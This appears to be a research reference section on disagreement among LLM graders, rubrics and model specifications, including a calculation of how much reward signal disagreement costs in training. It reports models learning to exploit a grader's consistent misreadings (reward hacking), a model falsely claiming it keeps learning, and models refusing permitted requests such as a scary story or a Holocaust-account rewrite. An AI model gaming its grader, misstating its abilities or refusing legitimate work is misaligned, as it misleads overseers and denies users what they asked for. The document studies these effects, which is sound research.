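Most of the graders in these experiments are small or more than a year old. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, included newer ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-5.4 and Google's Gemma 4. They kept the descriptions in a rubric and reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A score of 2 on the reversed five-point scale corresponds to 6 − 2, or 4, on the original.

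Graders sometimes change their scores even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore ran the original rubric twice and subtracted the effect of repetition:

excess disagreement = agreement between two identical runs − agreement between the original and reversed scales

The table shows results for two of the five benchmarks. SummEval contains machine-written summaries scored on a five-point scale, and MT-Bench contains chatbot conversations scored on a ten-point scale.

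| Grader | SummEval, identical runs | SummEval, reversed scale | SummEval, excess | MT-Bench, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points | 27.2 points |
| gpt-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 points | 6.7 points |
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points | 15.5 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points | 33.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points | 12.0 points |

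Across all seven graders and five benchmarks, excess disagreement ranged from 0 to 33.3 points and exceeded 2 points in 30 of 35 cases. The measure counts scores of 7 and 8 as a full disagreement, which partly explains the higher figures on the ten-point scale. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters did worse than the smaller 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

OpenAI's two newer graders were much less sensitive to the numbers than gpt-4o-mini on both benchmarks in the table, and the 4.2 points for gpt-5.4 on SummEval could be due to chance. But gpt-5.4 still changed 13.8 percent of its SummEval scores when it graded the same summaries again under the same rubric, although the researchers had chosen the setting that should produce the least random variation. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of objectively right and wrong answers, it changed 26.7 percent of its scores on a second run,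 and reversing the scale did not increase that share. Anyone who changes the wording once, without a repeat run for comparison, could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the wording.

Six of the seven graders were most sensitive to the numbers when they judged coherence or relevance, and least sensitive when they checked whether a summary was consistent with its source. The exception was gpt-5.4, which had its largest excess, 8.7 points, on consistency. Kim and colleagues suggest that a grader relies less on the numbers when it can check the response against something. Physicians and Korean students also tended to agree more on checkable criteria than on matters of judgment.

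Renumbering could affect a grader that returns a single rating (implicit aggregation), but it can't affect one that only decides whether a response meets a criterion, as in HealthBench.

It is less clear how much a change of phrasing affects the strongest graders. Hong and colleagues tested paraphrases only on GPT-4o-mini, and Choi and colleagues tested synonyms on models from 2024 and 2025. The results for gpt-5.4 suggest that the effect is now modest and often smaller than that of grading twice, but numbers and synonyms may have different effects. The failure to respond to a reversed criterion is much less likely to remain so severe. GPT-5 closely matched a panel of leading models in tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, which would be hard for a grader that usually ignored the meaning of the criteria.

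Better graders do not reduce the variation in how rubrics are written. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are far stronger than the models that failed the reversal test, but their rubrics still gave the same behaviour different scores. Computer programs did nearly all the grading with those rubrics, so a more careful grader would not have removed the differences.

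## Audits of constitutions and model specifications

People who write principles for an AI system vary much as rubric writers do, and someone has to combine their suggestions into a single text. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe asking 1,002 American adults which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform for large discussions, and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers reduced the 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate of naming agreement, because participants had read other people's statements before writing their own.

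Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, so a statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. They chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the constitution Anthropic was using at the time.

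*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares gives the smaller group some protection, but it also removes the questions on which the groups disagree. For example, a statement that put the common good above individual rights failed, and so did one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution therefore gives no direct answer about which should take priority, and the model applying it has to supply one.

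### Merging and rewording

Three researchers independently merged overlapping statements and resolved their differences by consensus. They did this so that an idea wouldn't count for more just because several people had submitted it. The process removed some details.

| What participants asked for | Merged version | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Show concern for all, keep opinions out and stick with facts; state only proven facts | Stick with facts over opinion | Concern for all; "proven" |
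| Give facts and all possible solutions; use only verifiable information; answer accurately | Provide only facts and answer as accurately as possible | All possible solutions; "verifiable" |
| Reflect both sides of the political spectrum; present all sides of a question or situation | Give balanced, objective information on all sides of a situation | The mention of politics |

Other principles partly preserve some of these ideas. The broader wording in the last row could still cause trouble, since someone who wants balance between political parties may not want balance about whether the moon landing happened. But when the researchers asked the trained model whether the landing was faked, it explained at length why it was real.

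The researchers then reworded each statement to fit the training method, which needs a way to choose between two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changed a minimum standard into a relative one. Even when neither response is scary, training on a "least scary" principle favours the milder one. The model trained on that principle refused to write a very scary story about death, while a comparison model wrote one. Whoever suggested the original statement may not have objected to scary stories.

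Another principle favoured the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". The trained model, when asked whether it could learn new things, replied that it was continuously learning and getting smarter. The comparison model correctly answered that new information did not change it. The principle rewards a response for suggesting that the model learns, whether or not it does. The researchers chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how common these effects are.

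The comparison model was trained the same way but with Anthropic's constitution, which shared about half its concepts with the public one. The two models scored almost the same on language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. So a large difference between the constitutions had little effect on general ability, but it could change the answer to a request that touched a particular principle. Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

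### Three judges and one specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for faults in specifications by creating situations in which two good principles conflict. They started from a list of 3,307 values that other researchers had found in Claude's conversations with users, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forced a trade-off, then two more versions in which the user leaned towards one of the values. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

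After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, from which they selected about 300,000 varied ones. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each request and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers used these descriptions as a rubric to score the twelve answers, and calculated:

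disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value

The threshold for high disagreement is a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result if six models score 5 on a value and six score 2. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. But models from different companies have different specifications and training, so these figures are weak evidence about how anyone reads a particular text.

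The test of OpenAI's Model Spec is more informative because OpenAI trained all five of its models in the study to follow that document. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the whole Spec, a request and a response, and judged whether the response complied. They could also answer "ambiguous", which the researchers counted as a failure. A majority of the judges failed all five models' responses on 1.1 percent of a random sample of requests. The figure was 5.1 percent for requests on which the five models disagreed strongly.

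Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the Spec, reasoning that if five different approaches all fail, perhaps no response could comply. But some of these requests may be hard. The result also depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five responses failed 9.7 percent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 percent of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

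The researchers compared the judges' verdicts on 5,000 responses. Claude objected to 48.1 percent of them, Gemini to 36.5 percent and o3 to 35.5 percent. The kappas in the table follow from these rates.

| Judges | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0.50 |

Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, slightly higher than for HealthBench's physicians. The requests were designed to be difficult, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

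Claude was the strictest judge overall, but strictness explains only part of the disagreement. The figures imply that Claude objected and o3 did not for about 22.5 percent of the responses, while o3 objected and Claude did not for about 10 percent. If the two had differed only in strictness, the second figure would have been zero. Training with one judge instead of the other could therefore reverse the ranking of some responses.

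### Phrases that divided the judges

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. An OpenAI model wrote a detailed outline without the two topics. One judge, Claude, objected, citing a passage in the Spec about "factual accuracy and reliability". The other judge, o3, approved because the outline contained no scientific falsehoods. The judges disagreed about whether "accuracy" covers what a response leaves out.

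In another case, a user asked for a full breakdown of a bank's algorithm for assessing loans. The model replied that it had no access to any bank's algorithm and explained a simplified, educational example. This time o3 objected because it classified the explanation as financial advice, which under the Spec's section on regulated advice needed a disclaimer and a suggestion to consult a professional. Claude, the stricter judge in the first case, classified the explanation as teaching and approved it. The two judges differed on what counts as "advice".

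OpenAI could probably settle either case by adding a sentence or an example to the relevant passage, but that would not be enough when principles conflict. One user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets a model push back like a "conscientious employee" when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Claude objected because the Spec allows a model to transform a user's own material even if it is sensitive. Both passages are fairly clear, but the judges disagreed about which one mattered more. Even with a precise definition of "conscientious", OpenAI would still have to decide which passage takes priority.

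A gap in the Spec's coverage can hide differences in quality even when judges agree. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges passed every response because nothing in the Spec distinguished the two kinds of refusal, so training on these verdicts would not teach a model to prefer the more helpful one.

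Even classifying a fault can require a debatable reading of the Spec. All of the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this breaks the Spec's rule about presenting views from across the spectrum, and they compare it to an example in which the model should help plan a tobacco company without moralising. But that example concerns moral judgment, and a business plan need not contain anything false. Another reader could easily decide that the refusal follows the Spec's principles on accuracy.

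The researchers report that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversight. They illustrate the faults only with examples, so it is unclear how much disagreement each kind causes. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since even gpt-5.4 often changed its scores when it graded the same summaries twice.

Another study found a similar level of agreement without setting out to create conflicts. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clifford and colleagues reconstructed constitutions from data on people's preferences and had different models apply them. Models applying the same constitution agreed only 73 percent of the time.

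### One reader's uncertainty and disagreement between readers

When two readers reach different verdicts, they may confidently hold different views, or both may be guessing at what the text implies. Yes-or-no answers don't show which is the case. Dong and colleagues designed a measure called DELTA that distinguishes the two. It applies to prescriptive text in general, including laws, contracts and policies.

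Each reader answers two questions about a policy and a case: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it? A reader who answers yes and then no scores 1, and one who answers no and then yes scores 0. A reader who gives the same answer to both questions scores 0.5, which represents uncertainty about how the policy applies. If m is the average of the readers' scores:

ambiguity on a case = 4 × m × (1 − m)

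This is twice the probability that two independently drawn verdicts would conflict, so it ranges from 0 to 1. It is also the exact sum of two parts:

- uncertainty within readers = the average of 4 × x × (1 − x), where x is one reader's score
- disagreement between readers = 4 × the variance of the readers' scores

One policy that Dong and colleagues tested prohibits expression that "undermines the dignity" of people on campus. In one of their cases, a professor displays a flag associated with support for the police. If four of ten readers thought the policy permits the flag (scored 1), two thought it prohibits it (0) and four were uncertain (0.5), the average score would be 0.6 and ambiguity would be 4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.96. Uncertainty within readers would contribute 0.40 of this and disagreement between them 0.56. Ambiguity would be 1 if all ten were uncertain or if five confidently said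 yes and five confidently said no, but it would come entirely from uncertainty within readers in the first case and entirely from disagreement between them in the second.

The policy's DELTA score is the average over all cases. The first part can be high because the policy is vague or because it doesn't address the case. For example, a ban on using AI for homework doesn't make clear whether a student may use AI to revise for a test. The measure therefore counts some gaps in coverage as ambiguity. Scores also depend on the choice of cases and readers, so they are useful only for comparing texts tested in the same way.

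To test the measure, the researchers wrote 20 policies on campus speech and took 20 cases from real controversies. Thirty people, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. The researchers also had a language model judge the cases while playing 30 invented people with different views. The rankings of the policies by human and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.48, which is only moderate but much higher than the correlation for a language model that just rated how ambiguous each policy seemed.

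Dong and colleagues also constructed policies that sounded vague but had clear consequences, and others that sounded precise but contained a disputed term. When a language model rated the policies' clarity directly, it ranked them in almost exactly the wrong order. This shows why asking a model whether a specification is clear is a poor substitute for having several readers apply it to cases. The researchers designed the policies to expose this weakness, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

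Evidence from real disputes is scarcer. Dong and colleagues cite a study of prediction markets, where people bet on future events and need to know exactly what counts as an outcome. Language models used a rubric written for the study to score the contracts for clarity. Given a random pair of contracts, one of which later led to a dispute, the scores correctly identified the disputed one about 75 percent of the time.

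### Annotators' discretion

Lists of principles rarely include weights, so whoever applies them has to decide how much each principle counts. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion". They studied two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, in which people had compared pairs of chatbot responses. Their principles were the 21 example statements that Huang and colleagues had written to start the public discussion. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better followed each principle, if either did.

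The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured a response or all those that did favoured the same one, which the researchers call consensus. Human annotators preferred the other response in 28.9 percent of consensus pairs in Anthropic's data and 14 to 20 percent in Peking University's, depending on whether they judged general quality, helpfulness or safety.

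Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as misreading or ignoring the text. Both descriptions are too harsh for Anthropic's annotators, who had never seen these principles and mostly used their own intuitions about harm. Some may have cared about something missing from the list, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of the principles. The 28.9 percent figure therefore measures how far the labels depart from GPT-4o's application of a list written later, not how often people misread the principles.

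The analysis of conflicts is more useful. For every pair of principles, the researchers counted how often each prevailed, and used the results to rank them. The ranking shows priorities that the annotators had effectively set but nobody had written down. Anthropic's annotators gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness and obedience, as one would expect in data about harmlessness, though no principle won every conflict.

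Buyl and colleagues then tested whether models learned these priorities. Two reward models, which score responses, disagreed with the human ranking on 14 and 21 percent of pairs of principles. The researchers used them to train two language models, which disagreed with the human ranking on 71 and 44 percent of pairs, slightly more than before the training. This could mean that the language models did not learn the priorities from the reward models. But one of the language models chose against the consensus of the principles about two-thirds of the time, more often than if it had guessed at random, so it may simply have struggled with the format of the question.

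They also point out that it is difficult to remove discretion from a specification. Adding principles covers more cases but creates more conflicts, while narrowing the principles reduces conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered.

### The case for leaving words open

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard. Someone who writes a rule makes most of the decisions in advance, while someone who writes a standard leaves them to whoever applies it. In the headache example, Lind's list of three symptoms is close to a rule, and Rao's "appropriately cautious" is a standard.

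Dong and colleagues summarise the legal arguments for open wording. It lets a law adapt to technologies its drafters could not have foreseen, and lets judges take account of differences between cases. It can also help people with different views agree on a text by postponing their dispute over the details. But people need to know what the law requires of them, and officials can enforce vague laws selectively. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand.

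Dong and colleagues tested the argument that ambiguity helps people compromise and found no support for it. In four Polis discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, ambiguous statements were no better than clearer ones at winning support from both opposing groups. In a British experiment on political discussion, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and won over few opponents. The researchers measured ambiguity only with simulated readers, and other differences between the statements may have affected the results. But the findings cast doubt on the idea that the public constitution's vaguest principles, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities", passed the vote because they were vague.

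The argument about unforeseen cases matters more to AI companies. In March 2026 OpenAI mostly argued for explicit rules. It wrote that "the cost of ambiguity increases" as models become more capable and act more independently. It argued that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people could not debate where the limits should be, and the model would decide. OpenAI considers a rule good if one reader can write an answer that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the lines, which is close to testing whether people read the rule the same way. But OpenAI also compared its Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs interpretation.

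The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on models' judgment in situations their instructions don't address, but the change is fairly narrow. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style, kept firm safety boundaries and added guidance on using context. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that most of the style rules are gone. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

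In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but argues that they can fail in unanticipated situations. It also worries about what a model learns from following a rule that doesn't fit the case. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even to people who don't need it, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people.

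One objection to an open standard is that it only moves the variation from the author to the reader. Using a single grader would make the verdicts more consistent, but the model would then learn that grader's interpretation. Courts can correct individual interpretations through review by higher courts and the gradual build-up of precedent. But Buyl and colleagues note that an AI system can repeat a questionable interpretation across millions of conversations before anyone reviews it.

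Examples can provide something like precedent. OpenAI's examples are mostly short, hard cases near a boundary, each with a response that complies with the specification and one that doesn't. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a reader what to do in difficult cases.

Being strict about safety and flexible about style probably makes sense, since users want different styles and a bad stylistic choice rarely does serious harm. But readers may also agree least about style. The three Korean graders, for example, hardly agreed at all about natural phrasing.

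Readers can also interpret rules differently, as the dispute over what counts as regulated advice showed. General principles can also work reasonably well. *C3AI* (2025) cites a study by Kundu and colleagues in which models trained on a few general principles about the good of humanity were relatively harmless, although specific principles gave finer control over behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the Model Spec from 2025, so their results can't show whether the latest revision increased or reduced disagreement. OpenAI could find out by having the same graders apply both versions to the same responses.

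## A calculation of how much reward signal is lost

This section estimates how much disagreement reduces a reward's ability to separate good responses from bad ones, which counts of disagreement alone don't measure. The estimate is this reference's own, not a published result. It starts from HealthBench, where physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases and 77 percent of their verdicts were passes.

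### Why naming agreement is not an error rate

The Bell naming experiments can't be used to set a grader's error rate. Two people in those experiments chose the same name only 7 to 18 percent of the time, but a grader interprets the author's words and doesn't have to guess them. Also, two graders who make independent errors at the same rate disagree on at most half of their pass-or-fail verdicts, so no error rate would produce the 82 to 93 percent disagreement found in the experiments.

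The risk that does carry over is that an author leaves out a concept or names a neighbouring one. Suppose a good answer has 12 equally important, uncorrelated qualities. Scores from a rubric that covers 11 of them correlate at 0.96 with scores from a complete rubric (the square root of 11/12), and covering only six lowers the correlation to 0.71. One omission therefore looks harmless before training, but during training nothing rewards the model for keeping the missing quality, so that quality may get worse as the score rises. Adding graders doesn't fix this, because they all apply the same incomplete rubric.

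Real rubrics seem more sensitive to the choice of criteria than this. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) split rubrics at random into two halves and used each half to rank the same responses. On four sets of prompts, Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged only 0.12 to 0.27. Without ties, a tau of 0.27 means that the halves put about 37 percent of pairs in opposite orders. Ties and grading errors lower tau, and the two halves of a good rubric may disagree because they cover different things. Still, two rubric writers who each thought of only half the criteria would often reward different responses.

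### From disagreement to lost signal

To estimate the effect of reading variation, suppose every case has a shared verdict, the one that follows from what physicians have in common in how they read the criterion. Each physician departs from it with probability e. Suppose also that these errors are independent, that all physicians make them equally often, and that they are as likely on responses that deserve a pass as on those that deserve a fail. Two physicians then disagree when exactly one of them errs:

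disagreement = 2 × e × (1 − e)

Setting this to 0.225 gives an e of 0.129, so each physician errs on about 13 percent of cases.

A response that deserves a pass therefore gets one with probability 0.871, and a response that deserves a fail gets a pass with probability 0.129. Without errors, their average rewards on this criterion would differ by 1. With errors, the gap is 0.871 − 0.129, or 0.74:

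remaining gap = 1 − 2e

A single grader who compares the two responses puts them in the right order 76 percent of the time, gives them the same verdict 22.5 percent of the time, and reverses them less than 2 percent of the time.

The gap depends on the assumption that errors are symmetric. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the general formula in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards:

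remaining gap = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

The false positive rate is the share of bad responses that pass, and the false negative rate is the share of good responses that fail. Given the same HealthBench figures, the gap would be 0.85 if physicians erred only by being too strict and 0.51 if they erred only by being too lenient. The gap is smaller in the lenient case because about half of the bad responses would have to pass to produce that much disagreement.

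The correlation between a grader's verdict and the shared verdict doesn't depend on symmetry. At a pass rate of 77 percent, two graders would agree by chance 64.6 percent of the time. The physicians agreed 77.5 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.36, the same as their macro F1 implied. When two graders pass the same share of responses, kappa equals the correlation between their verdicts. If the shared verdict is all they have in common, that correlation is the product of the two graders' correlations with the shared verdict. Each grader's correlation with it is therefore the square root of kappa, about 0.60.

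For GRPO, 0.60 is usually the more relevant figure. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, and Gupta and Joshi note that this division adds a further factor to the loss. Under the symmetric assumption, 86 percent of the responses deserve a pass but only 77 percent get one, so the standard deviation is 0.34 for the shared verdicts and 0.42 for the verdicts physicians gave. After the division, the gap is 0.74 × 0.34 / 0.42 = 0.60 of its error-free size. This holds for one criterion in a large group with a typical pass rate.

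Averaging several graders' verdicts reduces the loss. Of the variance in one grader's verdicts, a share equal to kappa comes from the shared verdict, and the rest is error. Averaging k graders with independent errors leaves the shared part alone and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is the shared part divided by the new total:

reliability = kappa / (kappa + (1 − kappa) / k) = k × kappa / (1 + (k − 1) × kappa)

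This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, where it predicts how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. For five graders it gives 5 × 0.365 / (1 + 4 × 0.365), or 0.74, and the square root of that is a correlation of 0.86 with the shared verdict. (The match with the 0.74 above is a coincidence.)

### How much of the loss comes from wording

The calculation treats all disagreement alike, but better wording could remove only some of it. The lowest estimate of how much comes from HealthBench, where differences among the criteria explained 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. The highest comes from He and colleagues, who cut the entropy of their models' verdicts by 72 to 95 percent when they rewrote the most ambiguous rules. The table shows how the reward would change if clearer wording removed those percentages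 of the disagreement and the share of responses that deserve a pass stayed at 86 percent.

| Effect of clearer wording | Disagreement | Remaining gap | Correlation of one verdict with the shared verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Removes 3.6% of disagreement | 21.7% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Removes 6.9% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Makes every criterion as clear as HealthBench's fairly clear ones | 14% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
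| Removes 72% | 6.3% | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Removes 95% | 1.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Neither extreme is a reliable bound. The lower figure leaves out any fault that all the criteria share and may partly reflect their subject matter, as discussed for HealthBench. A share of the variance in disagreement also differs from a share of the disagreements themselves.

The highest figures come from rules that He and colleagues chose because they were ambiguous, which left unusual room for improvement. The readers were language models rather than physicians. Entropy also falls when all the readers settle on the same wrong reading, or when the new text is so narrow that it leaves nothing to interpret. The conversion from entropy is a minor problem, because for a panel of five a 72 percent cut in entropy implies a 69 to 75 percent cut in pairwise disagreement.

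The middle row is a reasonable working figure for an untested rubric, though it rests on a rough estimate of how much HealthBench's criteria vary. It is too optimistic if the fairly clear criteria simply covered easier subjects, and too pessimistic if they shared a fault that an author could have fixed. Better questions might help about as much as better criteria, since physicians disagreed on only 13 percent of cases when the user's message had no uncertainty.

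### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A rubric averages over criteria as well as graders. Suppose a rubric has 11 equally weighted criteria, the median number in HealthBench, and two responses should pass 8 and 6 of them. If a grader makes independent errors on 13 percent of verdicts, the better response scores higher 74 percent of the time, ties 16 percent of the time and scores lower 10 percent of the time. If five graders score both responses and the developer averages their scores, the better response scores higher about 97 percent of the time and lower about 1 percent of the time. Training then averages over thousands of prompts, much as the tests of search systems averaged over requests.

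Suppose instead that every grader reads "appropriately cautious" as "sends the user to a doctor". Any answer that does so gains one criterion out of 11, or 0.09, whether or not the user needs a doctor. This bonus is the same with five graders or fifty. Among otherwise equally good answers, those that recommend a doctor always score higher, so every update pushes the model further toward recommending one. Adding criteria makes the bonus smaller but no less reliable. The problem gets slightly worse with more graders, because adding them removes the random errors that sometimes hid the bonus.

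Panels of language models fall somewhere between these two cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, 100 people had also given their answer, and Kohli counted a departure from their majority as an error. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On average, two models' errors had a correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

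effective graders = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

For nine models, the result is about 2.2. The task was not rubric grading, and some of the "errors" were probably defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, but newer models show the same pattern on another task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 when they chose the better of two responses on the RewardBench benchmark, slightly higher than the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, so the choice of graders can matter more than their number.

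The next table applies Kohli's correlation to graders with the same 13 percent error rate as the physicians.

| Graders averaged | Correlation with shared verdict, independent errors | Correlation with shared verdict, errors correlated at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Two graders with correlated errors would also disagree on only 14 percent of cases, not 22.5 percent. A developer who compared disagreement rates would conclude that these graders were better than the physicians, although each would be wrong just as often.

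In most training runs a single model does all the grading, and its verdicts are far more consistent than the calculation assumes. When Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same response against the same criterion three times, all three verdicts matched in 96 percent of cases. They also found that 52 to 80 percent of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group. If 13 percent of verdicts were wrong and the errors were independent, a group of eight would be unanimous on at most 33 percent of criteria. So GPT-5.5's errors must be rarer than the physicians', or more systematic, or both.

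*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly objects to studies that simulate a faulty checker by flipping its verdicts at random, because real checkers usually give the same wrong answer every time. Formulas that correct a reward for known errors have the same limitation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one false positive rate and one false negative rate from a small labelled sample and applies both to every question. A rubric would probably need separate rates for each criterion, and even those would miss errors that depend on how a response is phrased.

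### Random and exploitable errors in training

Training tolerates random errors fairly well. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a small model to write Python programs and flipped some of the test results at random. Gupta and Joshi report that the model solved 20.8 percent of problems after training on correct results. When errors reduced the gap to 0.3, it still solved 16.0 percent if most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent if most were false positives. In another study they describe, flipping the rewards for 40 percent of questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. The tolerance depends on the model, however, because a Llama model in that study collapsed with 30 percent flipped. By itself, a gap of 0.74 would probably slow training but do little other harm.

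Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6 percent of its answers right, compared with 85.6 percent for a model trained with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. This suggests making a grader more consistent can backfire if its reading is wrong, because a model can more easily find and exploit a consistent misreading.

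Mahmoud and colleagues ran experiments that provide a check on this calculation. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same rubrics with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel of leading models on 17 percent of verdicts. If those errors had been random and symmetric, about 66 percent of the gap would have remained, and the model should have improved more slowly but in the right direction.

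Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share of them, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 percent on science prompts. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical prompts and between 19 and 28 percent on science prompts. The reward from the weak grader kept rising almost to the end, so it did not reveal the problem. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader kept most of its gain. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters learned to exploit the weak grader at about the same rate.

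Before training, the weak grader's macro F1 on a separate set of responses graded by medical experts was 76.3, compared with 80.2 for the strong grader and 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel models. Despite this gap of only about four points, the weak and strong graders led to very different training results. Each setting had only one training run, and the panel's language models may share errors of their own, but random error does not easily explain the rising share of wrong credits.

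In 36 percent of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the response met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required elements. In 35 percent, the response only implied the required content or left it out. In the remaining 29 percent, it mentioned only a related concept or the general topic. A rubric writer can reduce the first kind of error by splitting compound criteria, as long as the grader then applies each part strictly.

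A better grader did not fix what the rubrics left out. The split between judges with and without the rubric was widest in the medical run with the strong grader. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 86 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78 percent. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9 percent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. The split fits the earlier point about omissions, although the researchers did not test whether adding negative criteria would have prevented it.

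### Uneven gains and other graders

If a model learns whatever its grader credits most readily, it should improve more on some kinds of criteria than on others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report such a pattern in *Autorubric*, a paper on a software framework for grading with rubrics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 321 instruction-following prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria on average, using Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. Its average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by halfway through training.

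When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from both versions of the model, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and could have been due to chance. A smaller gain would be expected if the model had partly learned Gemini's way of reading the criteria. But the responses were also different, and the researchers had picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts, which inflates the 0.039 figure. Formatting may also be easier to learn than facts. The score later fell to 0.629, but exploitation of the grader is an unlikely cause, because it would have kept the training score high, and that score fell too.

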